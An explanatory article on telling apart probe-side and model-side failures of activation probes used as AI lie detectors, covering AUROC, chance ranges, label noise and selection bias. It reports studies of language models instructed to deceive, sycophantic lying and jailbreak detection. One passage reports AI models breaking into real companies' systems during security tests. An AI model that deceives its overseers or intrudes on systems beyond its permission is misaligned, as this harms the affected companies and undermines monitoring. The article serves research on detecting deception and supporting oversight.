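# Telling Whether a Failed Interpretability Probe or the Model It Reads Is at Fault

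## What a probe is and the ways its failure can arise

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network, most often a language model, to identify a property of the text the network is processing. The property might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the model. Safety researchers use probes as lie detectors because they take very little compute to run and might catch a lie that cannot be detected from the text alone.

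Probes often work in one setting and fail in another. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B a secret value, 0 or 1, and a system prompt directing it to deceive anyone who claimed to be a rival. A probe trained to read the true value when an ally was asking was right on every held-out ally trial. On rival trials, under one wording of the directive, the same probe ranked the two values almost exactly backwards, scoring 0.080 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The deceiving model may have hidden the truth or stopped representing it, or the truth may still have been readable and the probe may have learned something else from the ally trials. An auditor who has to report on the model needs to know which of these happened, and the score alone can't settle it.

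### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers called its activation, written h. In Llama-3.3-70B, this vector holds 8,192 numbers. In transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the activation at a given layer as the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

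A probe reads a vector from one site, which is a layer and a token position. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) probed the last token before the model answers "True" or "False". They found the upcoming answer easiest to read around layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B. Lie detectors often average the vectors over all the tokens of a reply instead.

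A linear probe computes a score s = w·h + b from an activation h, where w is a list of weights as long as h and b is a constant. The weights define a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. Logistic regression, the usual way to find w, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−s), and chooses w and b to make the labels in the training sample as probable as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights. A simpler method subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, w = μ₁ − μ₀. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) calls this the mass-mean probe; other papers call it difference of means. Logistic regression will use any combination of coordinates that separates the sample, even one that does so by accident. The difference of means is less prone to this, but it still picks up anything that happens to differ on average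 between the two classes.

The training examples often come from contrasting prompts, a practice known as representation reading. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model receives the same factual statement as its own reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers drop the last five tokens, so that the probe is trained on unfinished statements such as "The blue whale is the...", and then fit a logistic regression to tell the two instructions apart. Other versions take the direction along which the paired activations differ most. Of the eight probes compared in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026), the one that needs the least data uses a single pair, the answers "yes" and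 "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?", and subtracts one activation from the other. The labels in instruction-pair training record which instruction the model received, and it is an assumption that they also record whether the model is lying.

Most of these papers grade probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A perfect ranking gets 1, chance gets 0.5, and a complete reversal gets 0. Flipping the sign of a probe with AUROC a gives a probe with AUROC 1 − a, so the 0.080 above would become 0.920. A score that far below chance means that the site still contains information related to the truth.

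AUROC also does not depend on the alarm threshold. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested a probe on 139 replies in which Llama-3.3-70B falsely denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question. The AUROC was 0.936, but at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies, the probe flagged none of these lies.

### One question separates the two faults

The auditor trains the probe in one setting, the source P, and the probe fails in another, the target Q. The fault is probe-side if some probe of the allowed kind, reading the same site, would get the property right in both settings, but the training sample did not lead to it. If no such probe exists, the fault lies in the representation at that site and is model-side.

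Learning theory has a quantity for this, the error of the ideal joint hypothesis. Writing F for the set of allowed probes and e for a probe's error rate,

e* = min over f in F of [ e_P(f) + e_Q(f) ].

*A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) gives an upper bound on the target error of a classifier trained in the source. The bound depends on e*, the dissimilarity of the two settings, and a factor for the classifier's complexity and the sample size. Nothing guarantees that a source-trained probe will do well in the target when e* is large, and the probe can still fail badly when e* is small because the other two terms remain. The auditor decides what counts as a small e*, preferably before seeing any results.

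Whether the fault is model-side or probe-side depends on which probes F contains. Suppose truth appears at the site as a single coordinate x, positive for true statements in P and negative for true statements in Q. Any linear probe that is right in P is then wrong in Q, which is a model-side fault. Now suppose the site also holds a coordinate r that is 0 in P and 1 in Q. The correct rule is to take the sign of x and reverse it when r is 1. No linear probe can follow that rule, but a small neural network can. For the same activations, the fault is therefore model-side if F contains only linear probes and probe-side if F also contains such networks.

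An auditor who allows large enough probes could blame every failure on the probe, and the verdict would then mean very little. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) repeats the usual warning that larger probes need more data and may learn the task themselves, so their success may reflect the probe's capacity as much as the model's contents. It is sensible to choose a simple family of probes in advance and name it in the verdict.

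Where the probe reads matters as much. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes with the same recipe at two depths of Llama-3.3-70B and tested them on the same denials of knowledge. The AUROC was 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. Someone who had read only layer 20 might have blamed the model when the problem was the choice of layer. The layer-40 result is less impressive than it looks, though, because random directions there reached 0.926 at the upper edge of their central 95% range, and checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without using activations, gives 0.916. Among replies with identical wording, the layer-40 probe reached only 0.779. Natarajan and colleagues found that the layer explained just 2.7% of the variance in probe performance, against 70.6% for the choice of instruction pair. However, they compared only three layers of Gemma-2-9B, and an average over many probes is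 weak evidence about a particular failure.

Retraining a probe on the target data tests whether the information is readable there, but not whether one probe can read it in both the source and the target. Natarajan and colleagues' default probe scored 0.374 on one set of lies from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say what they do not believe. When they trained and tested probes within each of ten datasets, nine scored 0.993 or higher. Deception was plainly readable in those nine datasets, but none of the retrained probes had to work on the source data as well.

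In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A single linear probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. A suitable probe therefore existed for Llama-3.3-70B at the layer they chose, but training on narrower samples had not produced it.

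### Five causes of the same bad score

The simplest cause of failure is too few relevant examples. Natarajan and colleagues' training sets hold about 200 statements each, while the activations have thousands of dimensions. With fewer examples than dimensions, many directions separate the training examples perfectly, and the choice among them depends more on the penalty on large weights than on the data. These directions can give very different results on the target data, even though they agree on every training example.

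More data of the same kind does not help when the labels also fit a second property. In Jayabahu's ally trials, the true value is always the answer the task calls for, so the labels cannot distinguish the two. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. A truth probe trained on simple factual statements scored 0.070 on this test, apparently because it tracked compliance with the instruction. The probe with the most training data of the eight, 129,776 responses, scored only 0.032.

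In other cases the model may encode the property differently in the two settings. Ying and colleagues found some truth directions that work across many domains and others that work in only one. They also found that the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant makes the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B and 0.62 in the chat version. The encoding may also drift or flip within a single conversation.

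A change in the model's code does not always produce a model-side fault under the definition above. If truth lies along a direction u in the source and v in the target, and each direction is inactive in the other setting, then w = u + v reads both correctly. The one-question test would classify the failure as probe-side even though the model's code had changed. Because of this limit, an auditor who cares about changes in the model has to look for them separately.

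A probe can also fail because the property is absent from the activations it reads. The model may not yet have computed the property at that layer, or may represent it at another token. When Jayabahu made Gemma-2-9B work out the secret value by comparing two quantities instead of reading it in the prompt, even a probe trained on both ally and rival trials stayed at chance through layer 16, though it reached 1.000 in deeper layers. Absence pulls an AUROC towards 0.5, so it is a poor explanation for a score like 0.080.

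Finally, the model may be mistaken about the fact. A lie is commonly defined as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model fine-tuned to claim the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to misbehave for testing, and found limited evidence that most of them believe their supposed lies are false. If a model does not, the benchmark may have mislabeled its statement as a lie, and a probe that outputs "no lie" may be correct.

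Where the fault lies in this case depends on what the auditor set out to read. If the target is truth about the world, the fault is in the model, even though it concealed nothing, because no probe can reliably recover a fact the model does not have. If the target is the model's belief, the labels need correcting before anyone assigns blame. Von Klinski and colleagues handle this by using a "default belief", the position the ordinary assistant takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie. They sample five answers to each question and discard the questions on which the assistant disagrees with the facts.

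### Decodable and used

A property is decodable at a site if a probe can read it there, and used if the model's behaviour depends on it. The two faults concern only decodability, so identifying which one occurred does not show what the model's answers depend on.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example of the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model outputs. The correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the model's final internal state equals Z exactly. The model gives answer 0 a score of 0 and answer 1 a score of Z − 2, which is always negative, so it always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. A probe on the final state would still recover Z perfectly. Barez and colleagues note that in real networks, a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads.

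To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change its activations and observe what it does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use causal inference to explain why: a probe measures an association, which does not establish the effect of an intervention. If activations at some layer predict refusals, that is evidence that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it.

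In an intervention of this kind, Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along a domain-specific truth direction raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Performance got slightly worse when they pushed along the domain-general direction, even though that direction detects truth well across domains. So the direction that is the best detector for an auditor may have little to do with how the model arrives at its answers.

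Null results from interventions are also ambiguous. If deleting a decodable property leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model may never have used that property, or it may store a second copy elsewhere.

### What a wrong verdict costs

If the model has changed but the auditor blames the probe, the auditor would naturally train a replacement on new examples. The replacement may score well on the new sample and go into service. The model then gets a clean report, and nobody investigates why it now represents the property differently. If the probe was badly trained but the auditor treats its failure as evidence of concealment, the developer may retrain or withhold a sound model while the faulty probe stays in use.

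How certain an auditor needs to be depends on the job. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope" that lie detectors can be one auditing tool among several from a "strong hope" that they can support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs, such as 95% confidence that it does not believe it has a certain goal. Under the weak hope, misdiagnosing a probe's failure wastes effort, but other tools may catch the error. A safety argument that relies on the strong hope does not have other tools as a backup.

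Judgements about a model's internal state already change the findings of real investigations. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. It described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. After reading the models' reasoning more closely, rerunning them from edited transcripts and analysing their activations, it attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The activation evidence was the weak part. For Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, it only weakly suggested that the model's outward statements did not reflect its internal state.

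## Checking that the failure is real and that the audit could have detected the signal

Before asking whether the probe or the model is at fault, an auditor should rule out faults in the test. Wrong labels, a shifted token position, an outdated alarm threshold or a small sample can make a working probe look broken. These are much easier to check than a change in the model's representation.

The labels are often the weakest part of the target set, especially when the property is deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may just be carrying out a trained reflex. A model told to play a dishonest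 character may be following instructions in a fiction. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case a reply that contradicts its usual answer is honest. Smith and colleagues recommend changing what the model believes across closely related scenarios and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. This is slow, so an auditor might do it for a random sample of the target set.

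Random labelling errors change a probe's measured AUROC by a predictable amount. If a fraction q of the labels in each class is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the probe's scores, a true AUROC of A becomes 0.5 + (1 − 2q)(A − 0.5). With 20% of labels wrong, a true AUROC of 0.95 becomes 0.77. Such errors can't push a good probe's AUROC below 0.5 unless more than half the labels are wrong.

The auditor also needs to confirm that the probe still reads the same site. Chat models wrap each message in a template of special tokens, and a new template can put a different token in the last position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes probes that distinguished short-term from long-term choices in a Qwen3 model. The researchers first read the last token of the prompt, which in that template is always the same newline. The best probe was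 about 93% accurate there, and 99.2% accurate after they moved to the last token of the choice itself. The first position was worse, but it worries me more that it worked well enough for the problem to go unnoticed.

An audit should therefore match positions by their role in the template, not by counting tokens. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) does this for Gemma-3 and Qwen-3, whose special tokens differ but line up one for one at the end of the user's turn: a token that closes the turn, a token that names the assistant's role, and a final newline. The audit also has to carry over any rescaling of the activations. The Qwen3 researchers saved each probe's scaling with its weights and reapplied it to every new dataset.

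Sometimes a probe reads the same token position as before, but the signal has moved to another. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final prompt token of plain harmful and benign requests in three models. The probes flagged about 95% of new harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests inside misleading framing. Wherever Doda could locate the original request within a missed prompt, the unchanged probe fired on the request's own tokens. This is only weak evidence that the probe was reading the wrong position, because using the highest score over all positions also flagged every prompt in a harmless comparison set. An auditor who searches other positions for a signal therefore has to run the same search on negative examples.

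### A bad ranking or an outdated threshold

If every activation in the target shifts by the same vector c, every probe score shifts by w·c. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the old threshold flags too many cases or too few. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) calls this an operating-point failure. In a ranking failure, by contrast, the probe no longer scores positives above negatives.

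One study tested detectors of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, a linear probe flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Its mean AUROC across twelve kinds of attack was still 0.88 to 0.95. Resetting the threshold on real-user prompts brought false alarms back to roughly 5% or less, but on Llama-2 the share of attacks detected fell from 95% to about 70%.

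Both failures can occur on the same data. For one kind of attack on Llama-3, the linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.586, which is a ranking failure. A different detector had an AUROC of 0.918 on the same attacks but caught only 0.2% of them at its threshold. On Llama-2, the second detector caught 11% of this kind of attack at a 5.4% false alarm rate and all of them at 7.6%.

Error rates at one threshold aren't enough to determine whether the probe or the model is at fault. If a probe catches a share t of positives and flags a share f of negatives, its AUROC can be anything from t(1 − f) to 1 − f(1 − t). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a linear probe averaging its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts, with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Its AUROC could therefore be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.995.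 A second detector used a linear probe trained the same way but took the peak of a running average. It missed 1.7% of the attacks and flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts, which implies an AUROC of at least about 0.85. So a linear probe could read the signal, and averaging over all the tokens in a very long prompt probably diluted it.

The auditor should compute AUROC within the target set before changing anything. If it matches the source score, the probe may need only a new threshold.

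### Scores near chance and scores below it

An AUROC near 0.5 can have many causes. The site may hold nothing relevant, the probe's direction may be unrelated to the property, or the probe may be right in one subgroup and reversed in another, so the two cancel out. The signal may also be too sparse, or the sample too small, for any probe to show it. The sensible follow-up is to score the subgroups separately and calculate whether the audit could have detected a signal.

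When the score is well below 0.5 on a reasonable sample, the signal points the wrong way, possibly because someone swapped the label coding. If the coding is correct, the probe may have learned a second property that fit the training labels but diverges from the intended one in the target. The scoring procedure can also cause a reversal when the auditor trains and tests on the same small dataset by cross-validation.

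Leave-one-out cross-validation can push an uninformative probe's AUROC below chance. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, a "probe" that outputs only the average training label gives each held-out positive about 0.495, because 49 of the other 99 examples are positive, and each held-out negative about 0.505. Pooling these predictions gives an AUROC of 0. For this reason, *Cohort Effects, Not Treatment Response, Dominate Public Immunotherapy Cohorts* (2026), a biomedical study, warns against taking below-chance leave-one-out scores at face value. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) traces the problem to scoring all the folds' predictions together. Averaging separate AUROCs from larger folds removes the bias, according to *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), but the result is noisy in small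 samples. That paper also describes an alternative that holds out one positive and one negative at a time.

This artefact does not affect a probe trained on the source and scored unchanged on the target. Jayabahu's 0.080 came from such a probe, so that reversal needs another explanation.

Cross-validation can also overstate the original success when held-out data leaks into preprocessing. In an early analysis, the immunotherapy researchers corrected for batch differences using all their data before splitting it, and got an apparent AUROC of 0.995. If a probe's source score came from a similar leak, the probe may never have worked.

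### How far chance can move the score

When scores have nothing to do with labels, AUROC averages 0.5, and its standard deviation depends only on the number of positives, n₊, and negatives, n₋:

σ₀ = √[(n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12 n₊ n₋)]

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) bases its theory of when a probe can detect anything on this old result about rank statistics. The result gives these approximate ranges for a probe that is only guessing.

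| Positives | Negatives | Standard deviation | Central 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.132 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.097 | 0.31 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.39 to 0.61 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.029 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

Natarajan and colleagues' default probe scored 0.374 on one set of MASK lies. That score would be within the range expected by chance with 20 examples in each class and just outside it with 50. A score of 0.080 would be far outside it even with ten in each class. The size of the rarer class matters most, so 100 examples with only ten positives are about as informative as 40 split evenly between the classes.

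The formula assumes independent examples and no tied scores, so ten samples of the same answer don't count as ten independent examples. It also assumes a fixed probe. Hai and Li ran their whole cross-validation procedure on pure noise and found a standard deviation 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value, so they multiply σ₀ by 1.4 to be safe. Treating five reshuffles of the same data as independent repeats raised a nominal 5% false alarm rate to between 22% and 37%.

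### The best score a diluted signal allows

An audit can miss a signal even in a large target set if few of the texts contain evidence of the property. Hai and Li, who studied probes that read demographic attributes such as gender, call the share of texts with evidence the purity, α. A sentence that mentions "a woman" contains evidence of gender, while one that mentions only "a person" does not.

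Their model makes three assumptions. Texts with evidence form two Gaussian clusters of the same shape, one for each class. Texts without evidence form a third cluster exactly midway between them, whatever their label. The purity is the same in both classes. The separation s is the distance between the two class centres, measured in units of the spread within a class. (It is not the probe score, for which the letter s stood earlier.)

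AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, so there are three cases to average over:

- Both texts carry evidence, with probability α². Their scores differ by s on average, and the positive wins with probability Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.
- Only one of them does, with probability 2α(1 − α). The average gap is s/2, and the positive wins with probability Φ(s/(2√2)).
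- Neither does, with probability (1 − α)², and the comparison is a coin toss.

Adding these up gives the purity law:

best AUROC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

With s = 2 and α = 0.3, the terms are 0.083, 0.319 and 0.245, for a total of about 0.65. The same model and the same ideal probe would score 0.92 if every text carried evidence. An auditor who saw the score fall from 0.92 to 0.65 might suspect the representation, even though only the texts had changed.

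Under these assumptions the law limits every classifier, including a neural network, because no classifier can find evidence in texts that contain none. Even as the separation s grows without bound, the limit only approaches 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2, which is 0.755 at a purity α of 0.3.

### How much evidence an audit needs

To detect a signal, the best AUROC has to exceed 0.5 by enough to stand out from chance. Hai and Li require the excess to be at least (z₁ + z₂)σ₀, where z₁ sets the false alarm rate and z₂ the power, the chance of detecting a signal that is there. For weak signals the excess is about αs/(2√π), and in a balanced set of n held-out texts σ₀ is about 1/√(3n). Solving for α gives the lowest purity the audit can handle:

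α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

A 5% false alarm rate and 90% power give z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 1.282. With s = 2 and n = 100, α* is about 0.30, the same purity as in the example above, so that audit could barely detect the signal even with an ideal probe. The approximation is also slightly optimistic. The full purity law raises the threshold to about 0.35 and lowers the power at a purity of 0.30 to closer to 80%.

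Probes that have to learn their direction do worse than an ideal probe. On synthetic data, they needed about 2 to 2.5 times as much purity to detect the signal half the time. For s = 2 and n = 100, an ideal probe needs a purity of about 0.19, so a learned one would need roughly 0.38 to 0.48. At 0.30, a learned probe would probably miss the signal more often than not, so a null result would be weak evidence about the model.

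Sparser evidence requires many more held-out texts. An ideal probe with s = 2 needs about 130 for 90% power at a purity of 0.3, and about 1,100 at 0.1. Hai and Li's correction for cross-validation roughly doubles both numbers.

The auditor has to choose a value for the separation s without knowing its true value in the target. Hai and Li suggest fixing the smallest separation worth detecting in advance, and reporting "underpowered" if the sample is too small to detect it. Estimating s from data can overstate it. With 300 examples, 768 dimensions and no true separation, the obvious estimate was 3.24, while one that compared separate halves of the data was 0.50.

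A null result from an adequately powered audit doesn't establish whether the probe or the model is at fault. If the probe came unchanged from the source, the result shows only that its direction fails in the target, where another direction may work.

### Tests of the law and where it breaks

On synthetic data that met the assumptions, the law predicted an ideal probe's AUROC to within 0.006 across 35 combinations of s and α. Hai and Li then tested it on BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence carried a marker, all 24 probes scored 1.000. At a purity of 0.3 with 300 sentences, they scored between 0.67 and 0.73, and the predicted maximum was about 0.755. Across all purities, predictions based on one measurement of s had a median error of 0.015 and a maximum error of 0.048.

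The results for real models support the effect of purity much better than the effect of separation (s), because the measured separations ranged from 8 to 40 and the predicted curve barely depends on s above about 6.6. The researchers also gave the neutral sentences random labels, which guaranteed that one of the law's main assumptions held. Subtler properties may well have a smaller s. Even rewording the template sentences to sound more natural cut the separation roughly in half, and for gender in Qwen it fell from 8.3 to 2.8.

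If the neutral texts are not midway between the classes, the middle term changes, but the best linear AUROC still rises with purity. In the example with s = 2 and α = 0.3, moving the neutral cluster to one class's centre lowers the score from 0.65 to 0.63. A nonlinear probe might do slightly better than a linear one when the neutral cluster is off-centre. The cluster's offset from the midpoint was less than half the separation between the classes in 22 of the 24 real cases, and the other two showed no unusual prediction error.

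It matters more if the "neutral" texts carry information about the label. Hai and Li took gender probes trained without neutral sentences and tested them on sentences about people's occupations. The probes ranked the occupations by gender stereotype with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87. When Hai and Li made neutral labels follow the stereotype with probability 0.75, scores at low purity levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5, and higher purity no longer always raised the score. Counting explicit markers would understate the signal in such a dataset.

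The clusters may not be Gaussian or equally spread, in which case the formula is only a guide. If they lie on a curved surface, a linear probe can miss some of the separation between them. A more flexible probe may not recover it at these sample sizes. Across 72 settings on the real models, small neural networks scored a median of 0.015 below linear probes, and kernel classifiers scored a median of 0.068 below them.

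Lie detection may also break the equal-purity assumption. If a fraction α of the replies labelled as lies carry evidence of lying and all the honest replies form one ordinary cluster, the best linear AUROC is αΦ(s/√2) + (1 − α)/2, where s is now the distance between the lies that carry evidence and the honest replies. With α = 0.3 and s = 2, the best AUROC is about 0.63. An auditor should work out which texts could carry evidence before using the sample sizes above.

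## Recording how the probe's training examples were chosen

After confirming a failure, an auditor should examine the probe's training set. A probe's builders rarely label a random sample of the model's behavior. They write prompts, discard unclear replies and balance the classes, and any of these steps can produce a probe that works only on the cases they kept. An auditor who doesn't know which cases the builders left out may mistake the probe's failure on them for a change in the model.

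Take the pool of cases that might have entered the training set. Each case has an indicator S, equal to 1 if it entered and 0 if it did not. It also has an activation h, a label Y (say 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest reply) and recorded variables Z, such as topic, length and prompt template. Selection is the process that sets S. Its effect on what a probe can learn from h depends on one ratio:

k(h) = P(S = 1 | h, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | h, Y = 0)

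The ratio k(h) is the chance that a lie with activation h enters the training set, divided by the chance for an honest reply with the same activation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reply with activation h is a lie are k(h) times as high in the training set as in the pool.

### Three patterns of selection

In the simplest pattern, selection doesn't depend on the activations or the label. A team might draw 500 of 10,000 logged replies at random and label them all. Then k(h) is 1 everywhere, and the only effect of selection is a smaller sample.

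More often, selection depends on recorded variables. The team might label mostly short factual questions, or mostly conversations in one prompt template. The training set then has too many examples of some kinds and too few of others, but the share of lies within each kind is right if lies and honest replies of that kind are equally likely to be chosen. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, argues that logistic regression still works under this kind of selection, because it models the probability of the label given the input, which the selection doesn't change. In a test on a standard dataset, Zadrozny made people under 30 nine times as likely as older people to enter the training set. The gap in error between training on biased and unbiased samples shrank as the samples grew.

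The argument may not hold for probes, because it assumes that the logistic formula has the right shape. If the true boundary between lies and honest replies is curved, the best linear approximation depends on where the training cases fall, and a probe trained on short questions may do badly on long ones. The argument also assumes that the input contains whatever drove the selection. If the builders chose cases by topic and the activation does not encode topic, k(h) can differ from 1 even though selection was fair within each topic.

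The most troublesome pattern is selection on the label itself, or on causes of the label that nobody recorded. Builders may keep only the lies that a judge model caught, or only the answers that the model gave confidently. Suppose every honest reply enters the training set, along with 90% of clumsy lies and 10% of smooth ones. If half the replies with smooth-looking activations in the pool are lies, only about 9% of those in the training set are. The probe will learn that such activations are a sign of honesty. (If the builders file the missed lies as honest instead of discarding them, they add a labelling error too.)

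Von Klinski and colleagues keep only questions on which the ordinary assistant agrees with the facts. This filter makes the labels more trustworthy, but it may also remove the doubtful cases that a deployed probe will have to handle.

Balancing the classes at random is a harmless form of selection on the label. It makes k the same at every h, so if the logistic formula fits, balancing adds log k to the probe's constant b. This moves the threshold without changing the ranking.

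### Selection alone can reverse a probe

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) shows how selection can push a classifier's ranking below chance. It studies models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) and learn from diagnoses that exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG, and doctors also use symptoms and blood tests, which the models never see, to decide whom to test. A patient who is tested despite a normal-looking ECG usually has another warning sign, and so a high chance of disease that the ECG missed. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of illness.

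In their simulation, the input x runs from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming), and 70% of disease is of the kind that x does not reveal. Their equations imply these risks at the two extremes:

| Input | Risk among tested patients | Risk among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Most reassuring, x = 0 | 75% | 14% |
| Most alarming, x = 1 | 56% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would rank these two inputs in the wrong order for untested patients. Its AUROC across all untested patients was 0.38. The reversal required both selective testing and disease that could not be detected from the input.

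Their results on real ECGs are harder to interpret because the outcome changed along with the patients. Three models trained to predict procedures to restore blood flow scored 0.740 to 0.770 on tested patients. On untested patients, the researchers graded the same models on predicting serious heart events within 30 days, and they scored 0.381 to 0.478. The change of outcome probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because models trained to detect heart attacks scored 0.680 to 0.709 on the same untested patients and events. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310.

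The same thing could happen to a lie detector. Suppose reviewers label only replies that look odd or that drew a user complaint. An ordinary-looking reply enters the training set only if a user complained about it, so it is usually a lie. The probe therefore learns to associate the activations of ordinary-looking replies with lying. On normal traffic it would score below chance, and someone might conclude that the model had inverted its representation of honesty.

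In the simulation, Schubert and colleagues also tried importance weights, which make the training sample resemble the target. Weights calculated from the model's input alone did not prevent the reversal. Weights calculated from the true selection probabilities, which took into account information only the doctors had, restored a ranking better than chance. An auditor can make that correction only if someone recorded what the reviewers knew.

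### Four assumptions and how to check them

Most methods for separating a probe-side fault from a model-side fault rely on some or all of these assumptions:

- **Ignorable selection.** Among cases with the same activations and recorded variables, lies and honest replies are equally likely to enter the training set: P(S = 1 | h, Z, Y) = P(S = 1 | h, Z).
- **Overlap.** Every kind of case in the target had some chance of entering: P(S = 1 | h, Z) > 0 wherever the target has cases.
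- **The same labelling rule.** The source and target procedures would give any one case the same label: Y_P = Y_Q.
- **The same relation between activations and label.** The share of positives at given activations and recorded variables is the same in the pool and the target: P(Y = 1 | h, Z) = Q(Y = 1 | h, Z).

If all four hold, P(Y = 1 | h, Z, S = 1) = Q(Y = 1 | h, Z) for every kind of case in the target. An auditor with enough labelled source data could then work out how labels relate to activations in the target without needing any target labels.

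An auditor can use unlabelled target data to check overlap by training a classifier to tell source activations from target activations. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, consider a stricter condition, in which every case has a probability between η and 1 − η of belonging to either group. They prove that no classifier can then tell the groups apart with accuracy above 1 − η. If a classifier classifies 99% of cases correctly, η is at most 0.01, so some cases had almost no chance of coming from one of the two settings.

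The number of target cases that the classifier assigns to the target with near certainty is more informative than its accuracy. An accuracy near 50% doesn't prove that the source and target overlap, because the classifier may be weak or the part of the target missing from the source may be small. High accuracy can also come from harmless source cases that resemble nothing in the target.

Activations make overlap hard to satisfy. D'Amour and colleagues point out that recording more variables makes ignorable selection more plausible but overlap less plausible, because the variables come closer to predicting exactly which group a case belongs to. An activation vector of 8,192 numbers may separate two prompt templates almost perfectly. If the source and target differ only because of a few recorded variables, such as topic and length, overlap on those variables is enough, but the auditor then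 has to defend the claim that nothing else differs.

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) explains that when cases fall into discrete kinds and selection ignores the label, counting is enough to estimate the probability that a case of each kind was selected. If 300 of 1,000 medical conversations entered the training set and 3 of 1,000 legal ones did, the estimates are 0.3 and 0.003. The conversations left out don't need labels, but the builders need to have recorded how many there were.

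Leaving a kind of case out of the training examples hurts a probe more for some properties than for others. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT with one kind of conversation and tested them on other kinds. On conversations written by language models, the AUROC was 0.98 for detecting high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for replies that follow the user's instruction. On real conversations, the scores were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59. An instruction-following probe that was not trained on some kind of conversation is therefore much more suspect than a high-stakes probe with the same gap in its training examples.

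Checking the labelling rule requires target labels. The auditor runs both labelling procedures on the same sample of target cases and counts the disagreements.

Checking the relation between activations and label also requires target labels, and the result is ambiguous. Suppose the odds of a lie at h are m(h) times as high in the target as in the original pool. Then

(odds in the target) / (odds in the training set) = m(h) / k(h)

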